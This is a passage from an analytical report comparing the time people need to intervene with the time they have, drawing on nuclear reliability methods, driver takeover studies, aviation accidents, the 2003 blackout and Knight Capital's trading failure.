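The results depend heavily on σ, which nobody knows well. For analysts who have only a single estimate of the time required, the NRC describes a method that sets σ at 0.28, a figure derived from work inside control rooms. But Chang, who works on the method at the NRC, reports that in the simulator experiments behind that figure, the 95th percentile could be up to six times the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.1. For long tasks, he thinks a factor of two is a reasonable bound, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.4. In the example with 30 minutes available, a σ of 0.28 gives a 0.05% chance of being late, and a σ of 1.1 gives 20%. Short tasks seem to vary most, so 0.28 looks especially doubtful for a response that typically takes 12 minutes.

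The same uncertainty affects the fire panel's factor of two. If the demonstrated time equals the median, doubling it leaves 0.7% of responses too late when σ is 0.28, but 12% when σ is 0.6. The panel had discussed a 1% chance of failure as an example of its aim, though it thought exact targets impractical. Its factor would achieve that 1% only if times varied fairly little. The actions it considered take place outside the control room, where Chang says there is hardly any data and the NRC suspects that times vary more.

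The chance of being late also depends on the shape of the distribution. The NRC repeated its worked example with several distributions for the time available, all with the same median and 95th percentile. The chance of being late was 0.3% with a lognormal distribution and 2.5% with a Weibull. I would be wary of claims that depend on the exact percentage.

 

A comparison between two designs is on firmer ground, because extra time lowers the probability whatever the curve.

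Where there are no measurements, analysts ask experienced operators for estimates, which tend to be optimistic. In one extreme case in the NRC fire guide, people estimated that they could line up, start and control a set of emergency pumping equipment within 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. To estimate how much the time varies between crews, the NRC suggests asking experts what share of crews would finish by a low estimate and by a high one. Answering requires knowledge of the slowest few per cent of responses, which an expert may not have seen even in a long career.

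Simulators provide real measurements, but crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong and may notice it sooner than a crew on an uneventful night shift. The method counts errors separately, so it defines the time required as the time taken without mistakes. But Chang points out that the recorded times include crews who made mistakes, such as starting on the wrong procedure and later finding the right one. Including these crews could make the spread of times look too wide and count some errors twice.

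The chance of a long total time also depends on whether the durations of the steps are independent. Suppose a response has four steps, each with a median of 3 minutes and a σ of 0.6. If a crew's speed at one step doesn't affect its speed at the next, slow and fast steps tend to cancel out, and the total exceeds 30 minutes only about 1% of the time. If a crew that is slow at one step is equally slow at all of them, the total exceeds 30 minutes 6% of the time. Tiredness or a mistaken first impression could slow every step, so an analyst who assumes independence will probably underestimate the risk.

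Separate actions can depend on one another too. A crew that takes too long over one task has less time for the next. Chang lists five links that analysts look for to judge whether one failure might make another more likely: the two actions involve the same equipment or function, happen close together in time, or share the same people, place or procedure.

Finally, operators' actions often change the deadline, but the integral treats the two as independent. For example, operators who adjust the flow of water into a steam generator also change how soon it will overfill. Chang thinks simulations in which the crew and the plant affect each other may handle this better. He recommends using fixed values for the time available until the NRC has guidance on its uncertainty, even though fixed values make operators look more likely to succeed than they are.

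## Measured and required times in cars, cockpits and control rooms

Hardly any timing data exist for nuclear operators working outside the control room, but researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over from automated cars. In a typical experiment, a driver sits in a simulator while the car drives itself for a while, and then a *takeover request* sounds. The *takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or a pedal. The *time budget* runs from the request to the moment the car would hit an obstacle or reach some other limit of the automation.

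The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals them to.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures come from 520 averages, each for a group of drivers in one condition of one experiment, so individual drivers must have varied more. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes the same point and adds that collisions are outliers in the distribution.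 *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, mistakenly describes the 520 averages as takeover cases.

Takeover times measured on the road are shorter. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. These drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the automation, so their times show how fast an attentive person can take over but are a poor guide to how fast someone who has been reading email would respond.

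Many experiments compared two conditions directly. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19* |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49* |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 |
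| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54* |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41* |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The effect of practice suggests that many experiments overstate how well drivers would take over on the road. A participant may take back control nine times in an afternoon, while the owner of a reliable car may go months between requests. The first attempt is closest to real driving, and it takes about a second longer than the next one.

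Other influences are less clear. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that older drivers are generally slower, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Findings on gender are also mixed. Drowsiness probably has a large effect, but too few experiments recorded it for Zhang and colleagues to include it.

Takeover times have the same long tail of slow responses as the times of nuclear crews. In one experiment in the 2026 review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, about 8% of them would have taken more than 7 seconds to touch the controls, and about 1% more than 10. The situation was not urgent, and some of these drivers would have responded faster if it had been. Conditions with longer average times tend to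 have a wider spread (the correlation is 0.82), so the average is least informative in the conditions where drivers are slowest.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

The time budget has the largest slowing effect in the table above. In one experiment in the 2026 review, drivers given 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. The longest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency requests. Their drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and those busy with a second task had longer and more variable times.

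Takeover time varies with the time drivers are given, so designers can't treat it as a fixed human limit. Drivers who have a minute may finish reading a paragraph first, so a takeover time of 20 seconds doesn't show that they needed 20 seconds. Underestimating the time drivers need is more dangerous. If drivers respond within 2 seconds when they have only 3, a manufacturer might conclude that 3 seconds is enough, although the drivers may have acted before they understood the situation. Liang and colleagues report that short time budgets are associated with fast takeovers and poor driving afterwards. A 2013 study found that even drivers given 7 seconds, the budget most often used in experiments, had low *situation awareness*, meaning that they had a poor grasp of what was around them and what would happen next.

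In cars, the time required grows with the time available, which also complicates the NRC's method for estimating the chance that an operator acts too late. Takeover times measured under one time budget may therefore be wrong for another.

### After the driver takes over

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, when the car may still be heading for the obstacle. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study at the University of Leeds, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control. That is more than ten times the average takeover time.

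Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed recordings from drivers using Level 2 systems on the road. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. *Time to collision* is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 30 metres behind and closing at 10 metres a second has 3 seconds. Wang and Zhou compared the lowest time to collision in the five seconds before the automation disengaged with the lowest in the five seconds after. In 78.5% of cases, the lower value came after the driver took over.

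It would be easy to conclude that these drivers were driving badly, but a good driver can produce the same result. If the gap is s, the closing speed is c, and braking reduces the closing speed at a rate b, then

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + s × b ÷ c²

The time to collision keeps falling until b exceeds c² ÷ s, which is 3.3 metres per second squared in the example. A driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared will stop closing the gap with 5 metres left, but the time to collision first falls from 3 seconds to about 2.2. Wang and Zhou also had no comparison group of people who had been driving by hand throughout, and drivers tend to intervene because a gap is shrinking.

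The recordings are better evidence of how much time to add for the last step, the system's response. The median time from disengagement until the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or regained its earlier margin was 2.1 seconds. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of cases had not reached that point after 5 seconds. Of 323 cases that reviewers had picked out as both safety-critical and closing rapidly, 40% had a time to collision of under 2 seconds after the takeover. In many cases, these drivers had received no takeover request. They were supposed to be watching the road and intervened when they saw a problem, so a Level 3 driver who has to look up from a film would need even more time.

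### How much time to add

Liang and colleagues call the extra time a *takeover buffer*:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Subtracting the takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten experiments leaves an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This is a useful rough figure, but it depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tried. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or longer. If an experiment compares only 4 and 7 seconds and 7 works better, 9 might work better still.

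A separate experiment in the review found that drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a chosen rate. With a 10-second budget, that buffer leaves the older drivers who had been reading 6 seconds to start. On the lognormal assumption, about 16% of them would start too late, although the average driver has plenty of time under the same budget.

One response is an *adaptive time budget*, in which the car predicts how long this driver will take in this situation, adds a buffer, and times its request accordingly. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested the idea in a simulator. Each of the 57 participants took control nine times at 100 km/h, with 7 seconds to avoid a collision, while traffic density and the difficulty of a memory task varied. No one crashed. In denser traffic, drivers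 braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results.

The budget was always 7 seconds, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the takeover time. A driver with a 5- or 6-second buffer had taken over within 1 or 2 seconds. The experiment may therefore show only that quick drivers also drive better, or that some takeovers were easy. It couldn't test buffers above 7 seconds, so it is weak evidence that the benefits level off at 5 seconds.

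The participants' own wishes are more informative. After each takeover they stated how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. Their preferred budget fitted the line

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

which gives 7.9 seconds for a driver who takes 2 seconds and 11.3 for one who takes 6. The researchers turned this into a simple rule: add 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 if it is longer. The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds did, reducing the average error by 13%. But since most drivers wanted more time anyway, a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done as well, and the study did not make that comparison. Nor did anyone actually drive with an adaptive budget.

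On the road, such a system would have to estimate the driver's state from cameras and other sensors. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues rate the evidence as strong for sensors that detect whether the driver is physically ready, but still emerging for those that track where the driver is looking or how hard the driver is thinking. If the system overestimates how ready the driver is, it will request a takeover too late, so designers would need to make it err towards early requests.

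The car also has to detect the problem early enough to give the driver enough time. At 100 km/h, it travels 194 metres in 7 seconds and 417 metres in 15 seconds. A map can show the end of a motorway many kilometres ahead, but if the sensors first detect a fallen load at 100 metres, no prediction about the driver will help.

### Whether a budget can be too long

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak, and then slowly decline. A plausible explanation for the decline is that drivers who receive a request long before they can see any hazard may take it for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. One study of two-stage warnings found that drivers preferred 7 seconds between warnings, and that with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task.

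There is little evidence, though, that longer time budgets reduce safety. An experiment that tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds found that 10 seconds was acceptable and that longer budgets added little safety, which suggests that safety levels off. Another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues proposed the curve for others to test, and its outcome measure combines safety with comfort and efficiency. A manufacturer could reasonably worry about requests that come a minute early, but the research gives no good reason to prefer 7 seconds to 10.

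### What rules and cars provide

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and switches off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop. This manoeuvre can't start until at least 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, according to the 2025 simulator study.

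Regulators chose the 10-second figure, which is in line with the experiments but is not a measured human limit. A 2017 survey of 17 takeover studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that 10 seconds is adequate, but that this depends on the driver and the circumstances.

The rule is also more generous than a 10-second budget in a simulator, where the car hits something when time runs out. Under the UN rule, the car starts to bring itself to a stop at the end of the period, and until then it must keep driving, including braking or swerving in an emergency. A driver who responds too slowly ends up in a stationary car, possibly in a motorway lane, which is dangerous but much better than a collision at full speed. The 10-second limit works because the car has a safe state to fall back on. In June 2026 a UN forum went further and approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving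 systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

Level 2 cars give drivers much less time. For *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues drove two such cars on a test track in China. In fast bends, the cars sometimes drifted out of their lane. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it crossed the line. The other left its lane in only one bend, where it warned the driver 0.47 seconds before crossing. Both cars switched off their lane-keeping functions as soon as they gave the warning. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection was 0.69 seconds, so even the fastest group of drivers would have been too slow on average.

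A Level 2 driver is supposed to notice the bend and the drift without a warning, and an attentive one has more than half a second to react before the car reaches the line. A driver who relies on the warning has hardly any time, although crossing the line is not yet a crash.

When the cars gave a warning in the obstacle tests, it came between 1.67 and 8.12 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle. Neither car detected an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, so neither gave a warning for these.

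Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds to take over safely when an obstacle is ahead. This figure is less precise than it looks, because it adds two averages. The first is 2.72 seconds, from Zhang and colleagues. The second is 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when test drivers took over from cars that had failed to detect the obstacle. An average can't serve as a minimum, since many drivers take longer. The 1.40 seconds also depended on the test procedure, in which drivers were told to wait until they were within 2 seconds of a collision. There were only two drivers, both young, experienced and expecting trouble.

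In October 2022, in one of the crashes that inspired the tests, a Level 2 car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down or warning the driver. Its steering control switched off 2.4 seconds before the crash, and the rest of the system switched off 0.65 seconds later. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds after the steering control switched off, which was 0.75 seconds before the car hit the guardrail. This response was quick compared with those in the simulator studies, but it slowed the car only to 87 km/h.

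### Cockpits

Pilots usually have more room around them than drivers do, but some emergencies leave them little time. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

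The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used a simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Its 2010 accident report describes 15 usable runs in which pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. Eight of them landed successfully. In one further run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia and did not reach the runway.

The pilots in the simulator knew what was about to happen and what they were going to do about it, so they needed almost no time to notice, understand and decide. Nearly half of their runs still failed. The 35 seconds were the investigators' allowance for recognising the loss of thrust and choosing a course of action. They tested this delay only once, so nobody knows whether 15 or 20 seconds would have been too long. Still, an airliner without thrust loses height continuously, and the crew could not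 have regained the height they lost while thinking. A study that leaves out this thinking time will make most emergencies look more survivable than they are.

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX used a much shorter time. It assumed that a typical pilot would respond within about 4 seconds if MCAS, the software that could push the nose down, activated when it shouldn't. This followed US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, which allows roughly one second to recognise a failure and three to react. Boeing had some evidence against this assumption. In 2020 a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the outcome catastrophic.

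The difference between 4 and 10 seconds matters because MCAS moved the horizontal tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who responded after 4 seconds would face about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took 10 seconds would face the full 2.5.

The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had also left out most of what made the failure confusing. The tests reproduced the movement of the tail, but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In both fatal accidents, that sensor also made the control column shake violently and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. On the first of the two flights, the crew countered the software more than 20 times before they lost control, but never identified the cause or switched off the motor that moved the tail. A reaction time measured to the first press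 of a switch would not have included those two steps.

Some cockpit emergencies are hard to notice. A captain who has had a small stroke, for example, may sit upright but stop responding. Airlines teach a *two-communication rule*: a pilot should suspect that a colleague is incapacitated if the colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. The rule works faster when the crew talk more often. On an approach to landing, they have checks to call out every few seconds, but in cruise they may not speak for several minutes.

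### Control rooms

Nuclear plants are designed to give operators much more time. Under the *30-minute rule*, which German and Swedish designs follow, designers must automate any action needed in the first half hour of an accident. Canada long used 15 minutes for actions in the control room, but for new plants it uses 30, and an hour for work elsewhere on the site. Safety analyses for Japanese plants and for boiling-water reactors in the United States have commonly assumed only 10 minutes. Some newer reactors can go for days after an accident without operator action.

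These numbers are evidently conventions, since a human limit would not vary by a factor of three between countries. They began as engineering judgements about how much time a crew should be given to diagnose an accident without being rushed. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected response times from plant records and simulators to give the American Nuclear Society's standard a firmer basis. The times in that standard depend on the kind of event and the number of separate actions required. This fits the evidence better than a single time would, since starting a pump from a panel and closing a valve in a smoke-filled corridor are very different tasks.

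The 30-minute rule protects against operators acting too slowly, but it doesn't stop them from acting too soon. At Three Mile Island, the operators mistakenly cut back the cooling water within about five minutes of the start of the accident. Not having to act for half an hour gives operators time to think only if they are also taught, through training and procedures, to use it.

North American grid operators also have a 30-minute deadline, but for a different reason. They run the grid so that it can withstand the loss of any one large line or generator. After such a loss, the grid may still work normally but be unable to withstand a second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's reliability standards, gives operators at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within operating limits that, if exceeded, could lead to widespread failures, and less time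 for some of those limits.

This period limits how long the grid stays exposed. If serious failures happened independently, once every 100 hours on average, the chance of a second one within 30 minutes would be about 0.5%. But real failures tend to cluster, because a storm can bring down several lines and losing one line can overload the next. In the August 2003 blackout, the cascade spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes of the loss of one critical line in Ohio. Operators could have prevented the blackout in the hour before the cascade, but not once it was under way.

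Operators may spend much of the half hour waiting for equipment. A 500-megawatt power station that can change its output by 2% a minute needs 20 minutes to add 200 megawatts. If the operators need all 200 megawatts from this station, they have 10 minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do. Cutting off customers is much faster, and operators may have to do it when they run out of time.

The table puts these figures side by side. The measured times are mostly for cars, and most of the longer periods come from judgement.

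| Situation | Time people took or may need | Time they have | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in a takeover experiment | 2.72 s on average to the first input; group averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s | Often 7 s before a collision | Response measured, mostly in simulators; budget chosen by experimenters |
| Driver of a Level 3 car under Regulation 157 | As above, with more time to regain stable control | At least 10 s before the car begins to stop itself, except in a severe failure | Regulators' choice |
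| Driver of a Level 2 car leaving its lane | As above, if the driver relies on the warning | About 0.5 s from the warning to the lane line | Measured on two cars |
| Pilots of flight 1549 returning to LaGuardia | 35 s allowed for recognition and decision | Less than 35 s; even an immediate turn to an airport failed in 7 of 15 runs | Allowance by investigators, tried once in a simulator |
| Pilots of a 737 MAX when MCAS activates wrongly | More than 10 s for one test pilot | About 4 s assumed | Certification convention |
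| Nuclear control room crew after an accident | Varies with the task | 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the country | Engineering judgement, with some later simulator data |
| Grid operators after losing a major line | Varies; power stations may need 20 minutes to respond | At most 30 minutes | Judgement about acceptable risk |

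## How automation delays the call for help and speeds up the failure

Automation can leave operators less time to intervene. Their cue to act comes later when automatic corrections hide a fault, or when an alarm system stops working and nobody notices. The total time window also shrinks when an automated process causes harm faster than people can react. Five accidents show how much time operators can lose, although in some of them the operators had enough time and other failings mattered more.

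### Corrections that hide a fault

Suppose a tank can lose 50 litres before something breaks. A leak starts at zero and grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. An automatic valve replaces the lost water, up to 10 litres a minute. How much time the operators have to intervene depends on what the valve does when it reaches that limit, and on whether they are watching the water level or the valve.

| Valve | From the first drop in the water level to damage | From the start of the leak to damage |
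|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Stays fully open at its limit | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Shuts off at its limit | About 4 minutes | About 14 minutes |

If the valve stays open, the operators are no worse off, because the level holds steady for 10 minutes and then falls just as it would have without a valve. Those 10 minutes help only if someone notices that the valve is opening. If the valve shuts off at its limit, the operators are left with a leak already running at 10 litres a minute. If they were watching only the water level, they have less than half the time to intervene that they would have had without automation.

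Something similar happened on China Airlines flight 006 on 19 February 1985. A Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The stronger thrust on the left pushed the aircraft to turn and roll to the right. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder on the tail. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, up to its limit of about 23 degrees. The times below come from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

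| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | The engine fails to speed up with the other three |
| 10:12:42 | The engine goes out, and the autopilot turns the wheel further left |
| 10:13:43 | The wheel reaches the autopilot's limit |
| 10:13:58 | The aircraft, which had been leaning slightly left, rolls through level towards the right |
| 10:14:33 | It is leaning 23 degrees to the right |
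| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot, with the aircraft leaning 64 degrees to the right |
| 10:15:23 | The aircraft has rolled right over and fallen more than 10,000 feet |

The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two people suffered serious injuries.

The crew knew about the engine almost at once, because the flight engineer saw that its gauges did not respond to the throttle. They did not know how much of its available control the autopilot had used. For nearly three minutes, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level read normal or showed a very slight lean to the left, away from the danger. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign was the tilted control wheel, which pilots do not normally check, and the captain did not have his hands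 on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

Disconnecting the autopilot then removed its correction, as happens when the valve shuts off. The wheel returned to the centre within about 4 seconds. The captain had to work out what the aircraft was doing when it already needed an immediate, correct response. He became disoriented, and his first control movements probably made the roll worse.

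More time alone would probably not have helped, but a warning that the autopilot was close to its limit might have. The crew had 3 minutes 40 seconds between the first engine trouble and the disconnection, which the NTSB called "more than enough". Under the procedure in his training manual, the captain should have used the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnected the autopilot, but he watched the airspeed instead.

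A commentary on the University of Bielefeld's *A 1985 B747 Incident* page argues that the main mistake was instead flying too high to stay level on three engines. The NTSB's figures partly support this, since the best long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet. But the same engine had lost thrust on two other flights that week, at 41,000 and 43,000 feet, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued. The accident was therefore not inevitable, although the altitude made a quick descent necessary.

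Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006*, written by a pilot, suggests that jet lag played a part. It was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. The NTSB considered fatigue but decided that the evidence did not support it, partly because the captain had followed the engine trouble as it developed. The first officer noticed both the falling speed and the lean to the right despite having rested less than the captain, but fatigue may still have affected the captain.

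### A handover without an explanation

The autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected suddenly when the airspeed measurements failed, rather than masking a growing fault. The pilots then had to find out why it had disconnected.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. A few minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

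| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | A copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. It then *stalled*, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew never did for long enough, and everyone on board died.

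The crew had less than the full 4 minutes 23 seconds to save the aircraft, because within the first minute it left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have saved it.

In that first minute, the pilots needed to do very little. The flight controls would have kept the aircraft practically level without the pilots pushing or pulling the stick, and small sideways stick movements would have kept the wings level. All the speed displays were correct again within about a minute.

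The copilots recognised the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds but did not connect it with the right procedure. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. Instead, the screen that lists faults showed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

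The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose.

More time alone would probably not have saved the aircraft. The continuous stall warning started 3 minutes 37 seconds before impact, and none of the three pilots identified the stall. A message at 2:10:05 that the airspeed was unreliable would probably have helped more than several extra minutes.

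Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes nearly all the events in the BEA's account as matters of crew training and expectations. There is a good case for this, since the copilots had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speeds at high altitude, and the shock of the autopilot disconnecting disrupted their teamwork. But the BEA also lists the displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents among the causes. Crews in those incidents had not used the procedure for unreliable speeds either, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Evidently, other trained pilots might have made the same mistakes with the same displays. Air France had begun fitting a new type of speed probe two days before the accident, but had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

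### An alarm system that stopped silently

A broken alarm system is silent, and operators who hear no alarm normally assume that all is well. Suppose that something goes wrong in one hour out of 100, and that a working alarm system detects 99% of such cases. After an hour of silence, the chance that something is wrong is about 1 in 10,000 if the alarm system is working, but 1 in 100 if it has failed.

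A dead alarm is harder to notice in a quiet, reliable system, because long silences are normal. If alarms normally come at random about six times an hour, the chance of hearing none for 51 minutes is 0.6%, so an alert operator might suspect a fault. If they normally come once an hour, the chance is 43%, and the silence is only weak evidence of a fault.

On 14 August 2003, the day of the North American blackout, the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed 51 minutes before the first serious loss on its network. The alarm and logging function failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's summary of the official investigation. At 15:05:41, a major power line touched a tree and went out of service. FirstEnergy lost two more major lines at 15:32 and 15:41. The loss of a fourth, just before 16:06, set off the cascade. By then the alarms had been out for 1 hour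 52 minutes.

The operators had other signs of trouble. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* records that one of them was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for help raising it. At 14:32 a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for this event, and someone could have asked why.

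The regional organisation that was supposed to monitor the grid also had a tool fail unnoticed. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes a piece of equipment there that updated the grid data every five minutes. After servicing it, someone failed to restore it properly, thought it was working and went to lunch. Two groups were therefore relying on tools that had stopped working, and neither could easily correct the other.

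After losing the first line, FirstEnergy had an hour to act, twice the usual 30-minute limit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators found in their final report that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

Without working alarms, another hour might not have helped the operators. Working alarms would have let them use most of an hour that they did not know they had. They would still have had to decide to cut off customers in Cleveland while the power was still on, which is hard when an operator is not sure that a wider blackout is coming.

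The failed alarms help to explain why FirstEnergy's operators did not use the hour they had. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, North America's grid reliability body, expressly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation, but its argument is about responsibility. It blames decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees clear of power lines. This is a reasonable objection to treating the blackout as a software fault, because FirstEnergy might have got through the afternoon without alarms if the trees had been trimmed, and better-trained operators might have noticed that the alarms had stopped working.

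### Losses that grow every second

The operators in Ohio had a deadline, and intervening before it would have prevented nearly all the harm. By contrast, an automated trading system that malfunctions can lose money from the first second, so the time operators need to intervene determines how much harm occurs.

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. Advisor.ca reports that Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders to the market, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The loss averaged about $170,000 a second, although it did not build up evenly.

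Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician failed to copy new code to one of Knight's servers, and no one checked. Some incoming orders therefore set off an old function that Knight no longer used. In 2005, Knight had moved the code meant to stop the software from sending orders to the market once the customer's order was filled. It had not retested that code, so the server kept sending orders.

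Knight's staff could have learned of the error before trading began. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes 97 automatic emails about it. The first arrived at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not generally read them.

Once the market opened, the staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function could then run on all eight servers, and the problem got worse. If the servers shared the orders equally, this step could have raised the proportion of orders at risk from an eighth to all.

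Knight could simply have stopped sending orders until it understood the problem. At the average rate of loss, stopping after 5 minutes would have limited the damage to about $51 million. The true figure is uncertain because Knight would still have had to sell the unwanted shares it held.

Extra time would have helped only before the market opened, and only if someone had read the emails, because the loss grew for as long as the system ran. The system traded much too fast for people to check individual orders, but 45 minutes was long enough for someone to switch it off. Knight's main failing was therefore in its controls and procedures, and the SEC (2013) also faulted the firm's safeguards. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls that trading firms should have, including one that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.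 Such a control could have acted within the first few seconds, before anyone understood what was wrong.

### Minutes of warning and seconds of collapse

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power. According to Digital Substation, restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The operators had about two hours of unclear warning signs, then a collapse too fast to stop by hand.

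The problem was excessive voltage. Alternating-current grids carry *reactive power*, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, which pushes the voltage up. Generators and large coils called *shunt reactors* can absorb it, which brings the voltage down.

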